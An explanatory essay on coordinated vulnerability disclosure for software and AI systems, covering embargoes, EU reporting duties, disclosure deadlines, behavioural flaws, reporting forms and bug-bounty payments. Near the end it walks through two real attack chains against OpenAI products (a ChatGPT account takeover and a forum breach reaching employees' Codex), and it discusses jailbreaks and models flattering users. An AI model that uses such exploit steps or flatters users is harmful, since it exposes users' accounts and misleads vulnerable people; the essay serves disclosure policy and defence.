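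It is less clear whether a miss counts as a vulnerability when a scanner works as designed but doesn't recognise a malicious file. Attackers write new malware every day, and no scanner recognises all of it. If every miss got a CVE record, the catalogue would fill up with entries whose only remedy is to update the detection rules. But people use a model-file scanner to catch hidden code, and someone who sees "no problems found" may drop other precautions. In 2025 the security firm Sonatype issued CVE records for several misses by picklescan, a scanner for pickle files.

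A policy can sensibly separate vulnerabilities from detection gaps by what the maker has promised. Winnow's makers promised an error for any file it can't read completely, so Mara has found a vulnerability. If Winnow had read the whole file but had no rule for a new trick, its makers could fairly call this a detection gap, since they never claimed to know every trick. The drawback is that a maker can have fewer vulnerabilities by promising less. Users should then rely on the scanner less and treat it as a way to catch careless attackers.

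Finders should also report detection gaps privately, because a public description of how to get past a scanner helps attackers whether or not the maker calls the gap a vulnerability. The maker can decide afterwards whether the problem needs a CVE record and an advisory or just a new detection rule.

### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is the maker's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, or restrict their accounts. Mara is unlikely to get into trouble for testing Winnow on her own computer. Testing the company's online scanning service without permission could break anti-hacking laws, so if she had no safe harbour she might not look for flaws there, or might not report what she found. A useful clause states which tests the maker allows and which it forbids, such as reading other customers' files. It binds only the maker, so a prosecutor or the company that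 hosts the service could still act against her.

The law often protects researchers poorly. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the safe-harbour project disclose.io, a legal defence proposed in Britain would cover only about 300 of 69,600 security professionals, and only when they scan systems. The newsletter also summarises a Cloud Security Alliance paper that found current safe-harbour terms don't explicitly cover research done with AI. If Mara lets an AI agent do her testing, she can't be sure that the safe-harbour promise covers what the agent does on its own.

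### The reporting channel and the first reply

On Monday 8 March 2027, Mara reports the flaw through a private form on GitHub. If a project has no private channel, a finder may post the flaw in the public bug tracker, where attackers can read it too. *Not a security issue* recommends that projects have at least a security file with a contact address, which a surprising share of widely used projects lack.

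Winnow's policy sets a deadline of three working days for a first reply, so Mara should hear back by 11 March. The reply tells her that a person has the report, even if they haven't reached a verdict. Without a deadline, she couldn't tell whether the makers were slow or nobody was reading the mailbox. Winnow's makers answer on 10 March and reproduce the flaw by 15 March.

If nobody answers a report, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. Anthropic will aim to do this after 15 days of silence under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

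### The embargo and the other makers

Mara and the company agree on an embargo of 60 days, until 7 May. Without an end date, the company could postpone the repair indefinitely while Mara kept the flaw secret.

On 22 March, Winnow's makers learn that a model-hosting site, Modelport, copied their file-reading code years ago and has the same flaw. If they released their fix now, an attacker could compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw and use it against Modelport, so they tell Modelport in confidence. On 30 April, Modelport asks for two more weeks, and everyone agrees to move the date to 21 May. A disclosure policy's extension clause should state who may ask for an extension, how often and for how long, or each new date may lead to another request.

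Telling more makers also has drawbacks. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. But a fix can take a long time to get from the maker of a component to the products that contain it, a delay that Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. A company in Modelport's position would then know to ask about the flaw.

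### Early publication, CVE record, advisory and credit

At nine o'clock on Tuesday 11 May, Modelport tells Winnow's makers that it has found an uploaded model that exploits the flaw. Secrecy no longer protects users from this attacker, and it keeps them from protecting themselves. Winnow's policy therefore limits the remaining embargo to seven days once there is evidence of an attack. The makers finish their tests and release version 3.2 on 13 May.

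They publish an advisory the same day, warning that versions up to 3.1 may pass files they have not fully read and advising users to upgrade and scan their stored models again. The new scan is easy to forget, but it is needed because upgrading a scanner does nothing about a malicious file it has already passed. The advisory also credits Mara, who might otherwise have less reason to report the next flaw.

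Modelport publishes its own notice under the same CVE number. Counting CVE numbers can be a misleading way to measure how many flaws exist. At least four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE numbers each. In other cases, maintainers released a fix without an advisory, so their users may not know they need to upgrade.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Winnow's makers also have a legal duty to report attacks if they sell the scanner in the European Union, where the Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required a maker to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of learning of the attack, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. Winnow's makers learned of the attack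 at nine on 11 May, so the early warning is due by nine on 12 May, the fuller notification by nine on 14 May, and the final report by 27 May.

The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. *Policy Pulse* reported in June that ENISA had not yet formally set up this platform, with 75 days left. The Act's requirement to have a disclosure policy takes effect with most of its other rules on 11 December 2027, although the newsletter told makers they needed one by 11 September.

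Mara's report in March did not trigger these duties, because nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw yet. Volunteers who give software away without a business behind it are generally exempt. The Act covers products on the market, so it probably doesn't apply to a laboratory's internal monitoring system.

The maker must also inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish technical details. While legislators were drafting the Act, security experts objected that government agencies would collect descriptions of unfixed flaws, which spies would want to steal. The final text allows a national team to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

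### Fixed deadlines or the maker's judgement

If the person who finds a flaw and the software's maker can't agree on a disclosure date, one of them has to decide. Microsoft wanted researchers to wait until it had a patch or another protection ready. According to SecurityWeek, the company was angry in 2010 when researcher Tavis Ormandy published details of an unpatched flaw five days after reporting it. Microsoft argued that publishing before a fix exists exposes users to attacks.

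Google Project Zero says that its researchers let software makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came. The team then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, it had published 95 of the 2,131 flaws it had reported without a patch, and makers had fixed the other 95.5% in time. It also reports that one maker's responses became 40% faster over seven years. These figures don't prove that deadlines speed up repairs in general, because there is no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, which could improve its figures without making users safer overall.

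Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the stricter rules the team announced on 13 November 2026. Anthropic shortened its own deadlines three days later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed timeline. The table compares how the three treat flaws they find in other makers' software.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
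|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | No fixed length |
| Extensions | None for software; rare exceptions for hardware | Possibly 14 days if the maker asks and is making progress; more in unusual cases | Case by case |
| Attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | 7 days, possibly 7 more | May publish without the maker's consent |
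| After a fix | Details appear on the original date | Full details usually follow 30 days after the patch | Details usually appear only if the maker agrees |
| The maker doesn't respond | Publishes at the deadline | Aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or inform the authorities |

Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, Google Project Zero waited 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw, so that users had time to install the fix. A flaw fixed on day 47 was published on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 was published on day 113. Now both flaws become public on day 90, so the faster maker's users get 43 days to install the fix and the slower maker's users get seven.

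Project Zero also abolished its grace period. Makers could previously ask for 14 more days, but only if they expected to have a fix by day 104 (Willis, 2021). Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a fix. Without the grace period, that number could have been as high as 298 (15%), though it would probably have been lower because some makers would have hurried.

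Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity and usually accepts the maker's rating if the two disagree. This gives a maker a reason to call a serious flaw "medium", since that gives it 15 more days. Project Zero avoids the problem by ignoring severity, reasoning that attackers are as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. But then the deadline doesn't help a maker with two reports and one engineer decide which to fix first.

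Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI normally publishes a flaw only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if it thinks the maker is unlikely to act or has not been diligent. A maker can therefore negotiate, but it can't tell from the policy when OpenAI will stop waiting. OpenAI also states in the policy that nobody may rely on it.

Companies can be less strict about disclosing flaws in their own products. In one version of its bug-bounty rules, Anthropic asked researchers not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until they had its written confirmation. The clause supports the researchers' right to publish but doesn't set a date for publication.

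### Ninety days when AI finds the flaws

An embargo works best if nobody else finds the flaw before the fix is ready. Anthropic now sees more cases of someone else finding the same flaw, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase must come from people sending more reports, so it doesn't show how likely a second person is to find any particular flaw. In May 2026 a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) suggested that maintainers who use a public AI service to work on a secret flaw might be adding it to the service's training data, which could make it easier for a later user to find.

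The benefit of a shorter embargo depends on how much it speeds up the company's fix. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of finding a secret flaw within 90 days, with the same chance each day. Their chance of finding it within 30 days is then 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. If a 30-day deadline makes the company finish its fix on day 30 instead of day 90, the risk falls from 50% to 21%. But if the fix takes 60 days regardless of the deadline, attackers have a 37% chance of finding the flaw before the fix under a 90-day embargo. Under a 30-day embargo, the flaw is public for 30 days before the fix arrives, and any attacker can read about it. Users can read about it too and perhaps switch off the affected feature, but many won't.

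Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helped attackers, because anyone skilled enough to turn a report into a working attack had other flaws to use. That argument is weaker now. Project Zero says that AI has reduced the time needed to turn a patch into an attack, and the team plans as if that time were zero. Its case for publishing now relies more on the chance that attackers will find the flaw anyway.

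Makers have more flaws to fix. Project Zero finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. The projects had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knows, patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Some of the reports were too recent for a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without a check by an outside security firm, so some are probably false alarms, which maintainers also have to investigate. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty until 2027 because so many AI-written reports were invalid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

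The makers that Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden switch to a short deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and might lead some companies to stop trying. They also feared having to fix the flaws the team reported before more serious ones. The researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out and give up. According to ITPro, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replies that volunteer projects fixed all but one of the flaws her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, and the other took 31 days.

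Silvanovich's figures and Anthropic's are compatible. A volunteer can probably fix one well-documented flaw in a month but not fifty, and a deadline doesn't give her more hours. For small projects, Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace before sending large numbers of reports may matter more than the length of the embargo. A fixed deadline is more useful with a large software company, because it gives the company a reason to hire more people.

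Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that ten findings were still secret after the 90-day limit. When Anthropic announced the 30-day deadline in November, it also gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. The extension was considerate towards maintainers, but software makers may now expect the new deadline to move too.

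A deadline also applies only to flaws that the finder has reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by 2 November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that maintainers wouldn't fix. The others are real flaws that Anthropic has not reported because it lacks the capacity. Attackers with a similar model could find them too, and no embargo on them has begun.

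## What if the flaw is in the model's behaviour?

Disclosure rules for software rely on the maker being able to confirm a flaw, repair it and tell users which version to install. Behavioural flaws often don't fit this process. Suppose Ladle, an invented cooking assistant that runs on another company's language model, sometimes leaves the salt unchanged when it halves a recipe. A cook called Ines asks it to halve 200 recipes and sees the mistake in 30 of them, or 15%.

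If Ladle's engineers repeat Ines's request five times, there is a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that they see nothing wrong, and they might close her report. Suppose they believe her and, with no faulty line of code to correct, add an instruction about salt. If the mistake then appears in 22 of 200 trials, that could be an improvement or luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 15% to 11%, they would need about 1,100 trials before the change and 1,100 after it.

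Ines has tested only Ladle, but other cooking apps may use the same model, and other companies' models may make the same mistake. Ladle's makers might also deny that this is a flaw, arguing that any cook should taste the soup.

AI companies make similar objections in their policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Nine of the ten policies that addressed model theft accepted reports of it. But only three of the eleven that addressed jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent, accepted reports of them, as did only one of the seven that addressed hallucinations, in which a model invents facts. Companies' reasons for refusing AI reports included a lack of demonstrable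 impact (eight companies), that the behaviour was expected (seven), that it couldn't be reproduced reliably (five) and that they couldn't patch it (two).

### The proposal of 2025

Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a different system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre and Appel summarise its three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report form. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept safety flaws as well as security flaws, and would offer researchers a safe harbour. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including model developers, app makers and government agencies. The center would also decide how long to keep sensitive flaws from the public.

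The centre is meant for what Longpre and Appel call transferable flaws, which often appear in several similar models. Ines doesn't know which company supplies Ladle's model or who else uses it, but a centre might. The drawback is that more people learn about the flaw. If a report goes to twelve organisations and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 46%. A leak could matter if the flaw is a safeguard failure, though it hardly matters for the salt problem.

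A centre can route a report without deciding whether the behaviour is a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel for disputes over that question. Organisers tried this at the hacker conference DEF CON, where they gave participants a description of each model's purpose and limits, and a panel handled disagreements about the reports. For Ladle, a panel could check whether the makers had promised correct recipes. But as with software scanners, a maker can reduce the number of behaviours that count as flaws by promising less.

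### Filling in the form

The report form has since become a website called FLARE-AI. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Their form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The table shows how Ines might complete the main parts.

| Part of the form | Ines's entry | What the recipient can do with it |
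|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | No harm so far; no use to someone with bad intent; no child sexual abuse material | Sort the report, here as a hazard |
| Reporter | Her email address, which she may leave out | Ask her for details |
| System | Ladle's phone app, its version, and "unknown" for the model | Test the same product |
| Time and session | The date, the hour and the session's identifier | Find the conversation in the logs |
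| Description | Ladle halves every ingredient except the salt | Understand the problem |
| Steps to reproduce | Her exact request and several of the recipes | Repeat the test |
| Frequency | 30 mistakes in 200 trials | Decide how many trials to run |
| Potential policy violation | Ladle's help page promises to scale any recipe | Compare the behaviour with the promise |
| Impact and severity | Slight for one cook, somewhat greater across all users | Set a priority |
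| Disclosure plans | She will write about it in a month | See how much time is left |
| Destinations | Ladle's makers and an incident database | See who else has the report |

The opening questions determine which later questions appear. If a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the site doesn't accept the report and directs her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can itself be a crime.

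Severity has two ratings, one for individuals and one for society. Researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues had pointed out that some behaviour, such as flattery, can look minor in one conversation but be severe at scale. If one answer in 100,000 strengthens a user's delusion, a service that gives 100 million answers a day does this 1,000 times daily.

The field for disclosure plans records whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Companies and coordinators said they need this information, but only two of the 12 older systems collected it.

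The frequency field is optional, although it may be the most useful one for a behavioural flaw. Without it, Ladle's engineers don't know whether five trials are enough to reproduce the problem. But if it were required, the form would exclude users who have seen a problem once and can't run 200 tests. A company that receives many reports of the same mistake from users who each saw it once could work out the frequency itself.

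### What has been adopted

FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Its creators want one submission to reach every affected developer, because reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly at launch. Reporters can still download the finished report and send it themselves.

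Nobody seems to have founded the proposed centre, but CERT/CC, which already coordinates responses to software flaws, has taken on part of its work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC's platform, where specialists review them and, where warranted, contact other affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This should work well for a flaw that an attacker could exploit in several products, but it is less clear how a CVE record would help with a behavioural flaw that results in oversalted soup.

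The 2025 proposal also intended the centre to be a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI doesn't provide this because it keeps no central store of reports. Longpre and colleagues warn that such a store would attract attackers looking for unfixed flaws. A US bill would have NIST set reporting standards and maintain a central database, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*.

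It is harder to tell whether companies have widened their own programmes, because Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, a few months after the proposal. The safe harbour has progressed further, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, evaluates many models, so it must repeatedly decide whom to tell about a flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, is meant to meet AEF-1's requirement that evaluators publish such a policy. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

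To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three further conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most conventional software flaws in AI systems should qualify. Transluce also includes a small minority of safeguard failures, either because they concern a grave danger such as biological weapons or because they work so broadly that someone could use them for such purposes.

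Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

A single deadline is hard to apply to a flaw that several companies share. Suppose five companies have the same flaw and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 60 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish in time is 33% (0.8⁵). If any of them missed the deadline, Transluce would have to choose between exposing the slowest company's users and letting that company delay publication for everyone.

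Transluce promises much less about behavioural flaws, which make up most of what it finds. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer in advance and whether to disclose the flaw at all. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep people from choosing a safer product.

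Transluce makes several exceptions. It may withhold dangerous details, especially when nobody can repair the affected systems, such as when people have already downloaded a model and the developer can't recall it. It may also keep some test prompts secret so that it can check later whether a developer has fixed the general problem. It may give no advance notice to a company that has retaliated against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives companies a modest reason to adopt such a policy.

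The exception for binding agreements may matter most in practice. A contract that gives Transluce access to a company's internal systems can override the policy. For instance, its agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says it will try to follow the spirit of the policy in such cases, but the 60-day limit does not guarantee the public will see results about those models.

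### Two cases on either side of the line

Suppose Transluce finds a technique that gets a model to answer most kinds of request it should refuse. Nearly everyone would call this undesirable, and criminals could use it. The third condition is harder to meet, because the developer can probably block the particular technique with a filter, but a variation may get through. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

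Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, so a fix for the specific technique is presumably enough for a flaw to qualify. If Transluce required a fix for the general weakness, hardly any safeguard failure would qualify. This matters because Transluce generally promises to publish security vulnerabilities but not behavioural flaws. Under the stricter reading, the failures that are hardest to fix would lose both the usual notice to developers and the presumption of public disclosure.

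Under either reading, Transluce could probably explain the technique to developers and tell the public only that it exists, which would be sensible. The exception for dangerous information allows this even after 60 days.

The second case is a model that flatters its users. It praises a hopeless business plan, and when a user says that strangers are sending her messages through the television, it agrees. Transluce lists flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as a behavioural flaw. It is hard to define because people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery, though few would defend agreeing with the user about the television. It may be fixable. According to El Colombiano's *Aquí podrá reportar los errores y daños causados por ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, OpenAI updated its models in 2025 after finding that they were excessively flattering and sometimes reinforced users' delusions.

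Flattery fails the test more clearly on the second condition, because no malicious actor is involved. A behaviour that harms users without an attacker can't be a security vulnerability under this policy, however serious or easily fixed it is. This is reasonable as a rule about secrecy, since there is no attacker to keep the information from. But it means Transluce makes no general promise to publish such flaws, so a user can't take its silence about a model as evidence that the model doesn't flatter.

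### HackerOne's safe harbour

To measure how much a model flatters users, a researcher might open several accounts and send thousands of automated messages in which she pretends to be deluded. A company's terms of service may forbid much of this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such terms, and how companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. According to Stanford HAI, companies have also suspended researchers who reported flaws.

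American computer-crime law gives her only partial reassurance. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But a study of flattery may not count as security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

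On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research on its systems as authorised. The company promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if somebody else makes a claim against her over authorised work. According to HackerOne's guide, the protection covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways round safety measures, so it should also cover the study of flattery.

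The advance authorisation is probably the most valuable part, because the researcher can show it to a court or prosecutor as evidence that the owner permitted her tests. But like any safe harbour, this one binds only the company that offers it and covers only systems the company owns or controls. Even if Ladle's makers adopted it, Ines would still lack permission from the company that supplies the model. The safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope either, so a company can protect research on flattery and still refuse to accept or pay for reports of it.

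HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, and the company may not withdraw protection from research already done. The company isn't supposed to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to common research practice. The guide names no arbiter, so a serious dispute could still end up in court.

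### Publish at once, or wait?

The case for publishing a behavioural flaw at once is that users can act on the news. Someone who knows that her chatbot flatters her can ask a friend about her business plan instead. If the developer has no fix in sight, a 60-day embargo means she gets bad advice for longer. Publicity also puts pressure on developers. Longpre told Stanford HAI that reports sent privately to developers tend to disappear, and that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either.

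Developers can reply that behavioural studies are easy to get wrong. The researcher may have tested an old version or used prompts that no real user would write, and the developer can't point this out before publication if it hasn't seen the study. This is a good reason to send the developer a draft, but a week should usually be enough for comments.

A public comparison may also mislead users if rival products share the flaw. Readers of Ines's article might switch from Ladle to a rival that runs on the same model and makes the same mistake. She could reduce this risk by testing the main rivals before she publishes, which takes time but doesn't require secrecy.

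The case for delaying publication is much stronger when a flaw helps attackers. A published technique for getting round safeguards might work against several companies' models, including those of developers who have not heard about it. Ordinary users can do little to protect themselves from such a technique, so they lose less from a delay than they would if the news were that a model flatters its users.

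Critics of secrecy usually reply that it doesn't last, since people already post many jailbreaks on social media, and that developers could ask for more time indefinitely if no complete fix is possible. These arguments justify a deadline for telling the public that a safeguard fails, but not for publishing instructions for bypassing it. Even the announcement helps attackers, who learn from it that a search is worthwhile. But without it, a hospital or school choosing a model would have to rely on the developer's own claims about its safeguards.

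Some findings belong in both groups. A model that gives in to an insistent user may also give in to an insistent attacker. A researcher who discovers this could immediately publish that it happens and how often, so that users stop treating the model's agreement as a second opinion. The researcher could share the wording that gets past the safeguards with developers only.

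## Who gets credit and payment for findings?

A researcher who gives the wording of a jailbreak only to the developer can't show anyone else how good her work was, so she depends on the developer to confirm publicly that the flaw was real and that she found it.

Public credit partly compensates researchers by helping them win clients or jobs. It also lets strangers judge a researcher's record, so a maintainer with fifty unread reports would sensibly start with one from somebody who has been right before. Users benefit too, because the maker's acknowledgement is better evidence of a flaw than a claim on the finder's blog.

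### Forms of credit

Commercial audit reports often name the people who did the work. Dahlgren's name is on both the safetensors and the ExecuTorch reports, for example, so a future client can look up what he and his colleagues found.

A CVE record has an optional credits field that can list contributors in roles such as finder, reporter, analyst, coordinator, sponsor, tool and developer of the fix. For the flaw in Winnow, the invented model scanner, Mara would be both finder and reporter. The record could also list the engineer who wrote the fix, the AI tool Mara used and the employer who paid for her time.

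Makers also thank finders in advisories and on their websites. In its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) promises to credit reporters who ask for it, by name or alias. But it generally gives no CVE number to flaws on its own servers, where most of ChatGPT runs, so many people who find serious flaws in ChatGPT will never have a CVE record of their work. They may instead be listed in a hall of fame run by the bounty company Bugcrowd, which OpenAI links to from its file on where to report flaws. Such lists usually give names but not what each person found.

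A bounty is a form of credit as well as income. On *チーム*, the team page of the security start-up Hacktron, chief executive Zayne Zhang lists credits in 15 CVE records. His colleague Harsh Jaiswal lists bounties of $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws that let him run code on their servers. Customers who can't follow the technical details can still see from the bounty how much Meta valued the finding.

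Bug hunters give mixed answers about what motivates them. In a study published in 2023 by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 159 hunters rated money and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as among the least important. In a 2018 survey by HackerOne, money came fourth, narrowly behind learning, challenge and fun. However, HackerOne recruits hunters and may want to present the work as enjoyable.

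Credit may still matter to hunters who rated money highly and reputation low in these surveys, because they may value reputation only as a way to get better-paid work. The surveys also provide little information about people outside bounty programmes, such as academics, who may get nothing for a finding except a publication.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI raised its maximum award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Ordinary awards stayed far below that, but the company raised them too on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex, its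 coding agent, and still pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

The bonuses multiply this base. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a new feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. A third bonus rewards loyalty to the programme, which has five tiers. The published maximum of $171,925 implies a factor of 1.15 for the top tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

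OpenAI also gave the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for finding it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The new figure assumes the highest ordinary base and all three bonuses ($30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15). If the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing, a newcomer with an excellent report on the same flaw in an old feature would get at most $34,500 ($30,000 × 1.15), which is still more than five times the old reward.

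The bonus for new features seems sensible because it draws researchers to code that few people have examined. The quality bonus pays for a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers find the cause and check the repair. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a flaw is no more dangerous to users when a regular contributor reports it. It may keep skilled people testing OpenAI's products. But outside researchers are useful partly because they don't need to stay on good terms with the company, and the bonus gives them a small reason to do so.

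### Five thousand dollars for an account

A week before the announcement, OpenAI fixed a flaw much like the one in its example. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Parameter could take over someone's ChatGPT account by getting them to open a shared conversation.

ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written. It runs the page's code in an isolated frame, which can't read the surrounding ChatGPT page but can send it messages. If the conversation also contained an interactive graph, the ChatGPT page loaded a mathematics library called MathLive, which accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who sent them. The researchers' preview sent MathLive a new keyboard layout that contained web code, and MathLive inserted the code into the ChatGPT page.

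ChatGPT's security rules blocked scripts from most sources but allowed them from YouTube. One YouTube address repeated part of any request at the start of its reply, so the researchers put their own code in the request, and the browser ran the reply as a script. They could then read a victim's private conversations and send them to another server.

The researchers' first version of the attack worked only if the victim connected an app that they controlled. They kept working until the victim only had to open a link. OpenAI rated the report P1, the top level on Bugcrowd's scale, and paid $5,000. The software developer Simon Willison called this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw (Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). The payment was also less than the $6,500 that OpenAI gave as the old price in its own example.

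Parameter may get more. OpenAI promised to pay the difference on awards from the 30 days before its announcement, or since 3 October. Parameter found the flaw in October, and Willison reported the payment on the 31st, so the award almost certainly qualifies. If OpenAI decides the flaw deserves the full $30,000, it owes Parameter another $25,000.

### From bounty hunter to partner

Hacktron received $6,500 for finding a way into OpenAI's internal code, but the money came on 1 September, too early for the extra payment. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the case and is published under the online names of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini.

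OpenAI's public forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program. On 25 July the three uploaded an image that exploited a flaw in libheif, the library that opened it, and took control of the forum's server. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of employees who had logged in to the forum. They used one employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository. OpenAI fixed the problems on its side about 14 hours after their first report.

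When OpenAI paid the award, it said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts. The award covered only the mistake in OpenAI's own system. But the researchers had demonstrated that mistake through the forum, so OpenAI in effect paid for the result of a test it had not allowed.

An older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules also tells researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop once they reach other people's data. Hacktron filed its report between 8 and 10 a.m. and opened the pull request that afternoon. If the same rules applied in July, the pull request broke them. The researchers say they chose a pull request because it proved their access without showing them anything sensitive, and a company might well underrate a forum flaw without such proof. But OpenAI already had their report, and they could have asked permission first. A researcher who does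 the same at a less forgiving company could face legal action.

The libheif flaw also shows how users can remain exposed when a repair gets no public notice. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix, and the Debian package that the forum used still lacked it. If somebody had reported the flaw at the time and received a CVE credit, the package's maintainers would have had a clear reason to add the repair.

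The publicity was probably worth more to Hacktron than the bounty. Its press page, *メディア*, lists more than two dozen items from the second half of September about the break-in, including one with a headline about whether the researchers went too far. OpenAI has since hired the company as a partner. Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron will concentrate on OpenAI's connections with outside services, the kind of weak point it used in July, and will get broader access to OpenAI's models.

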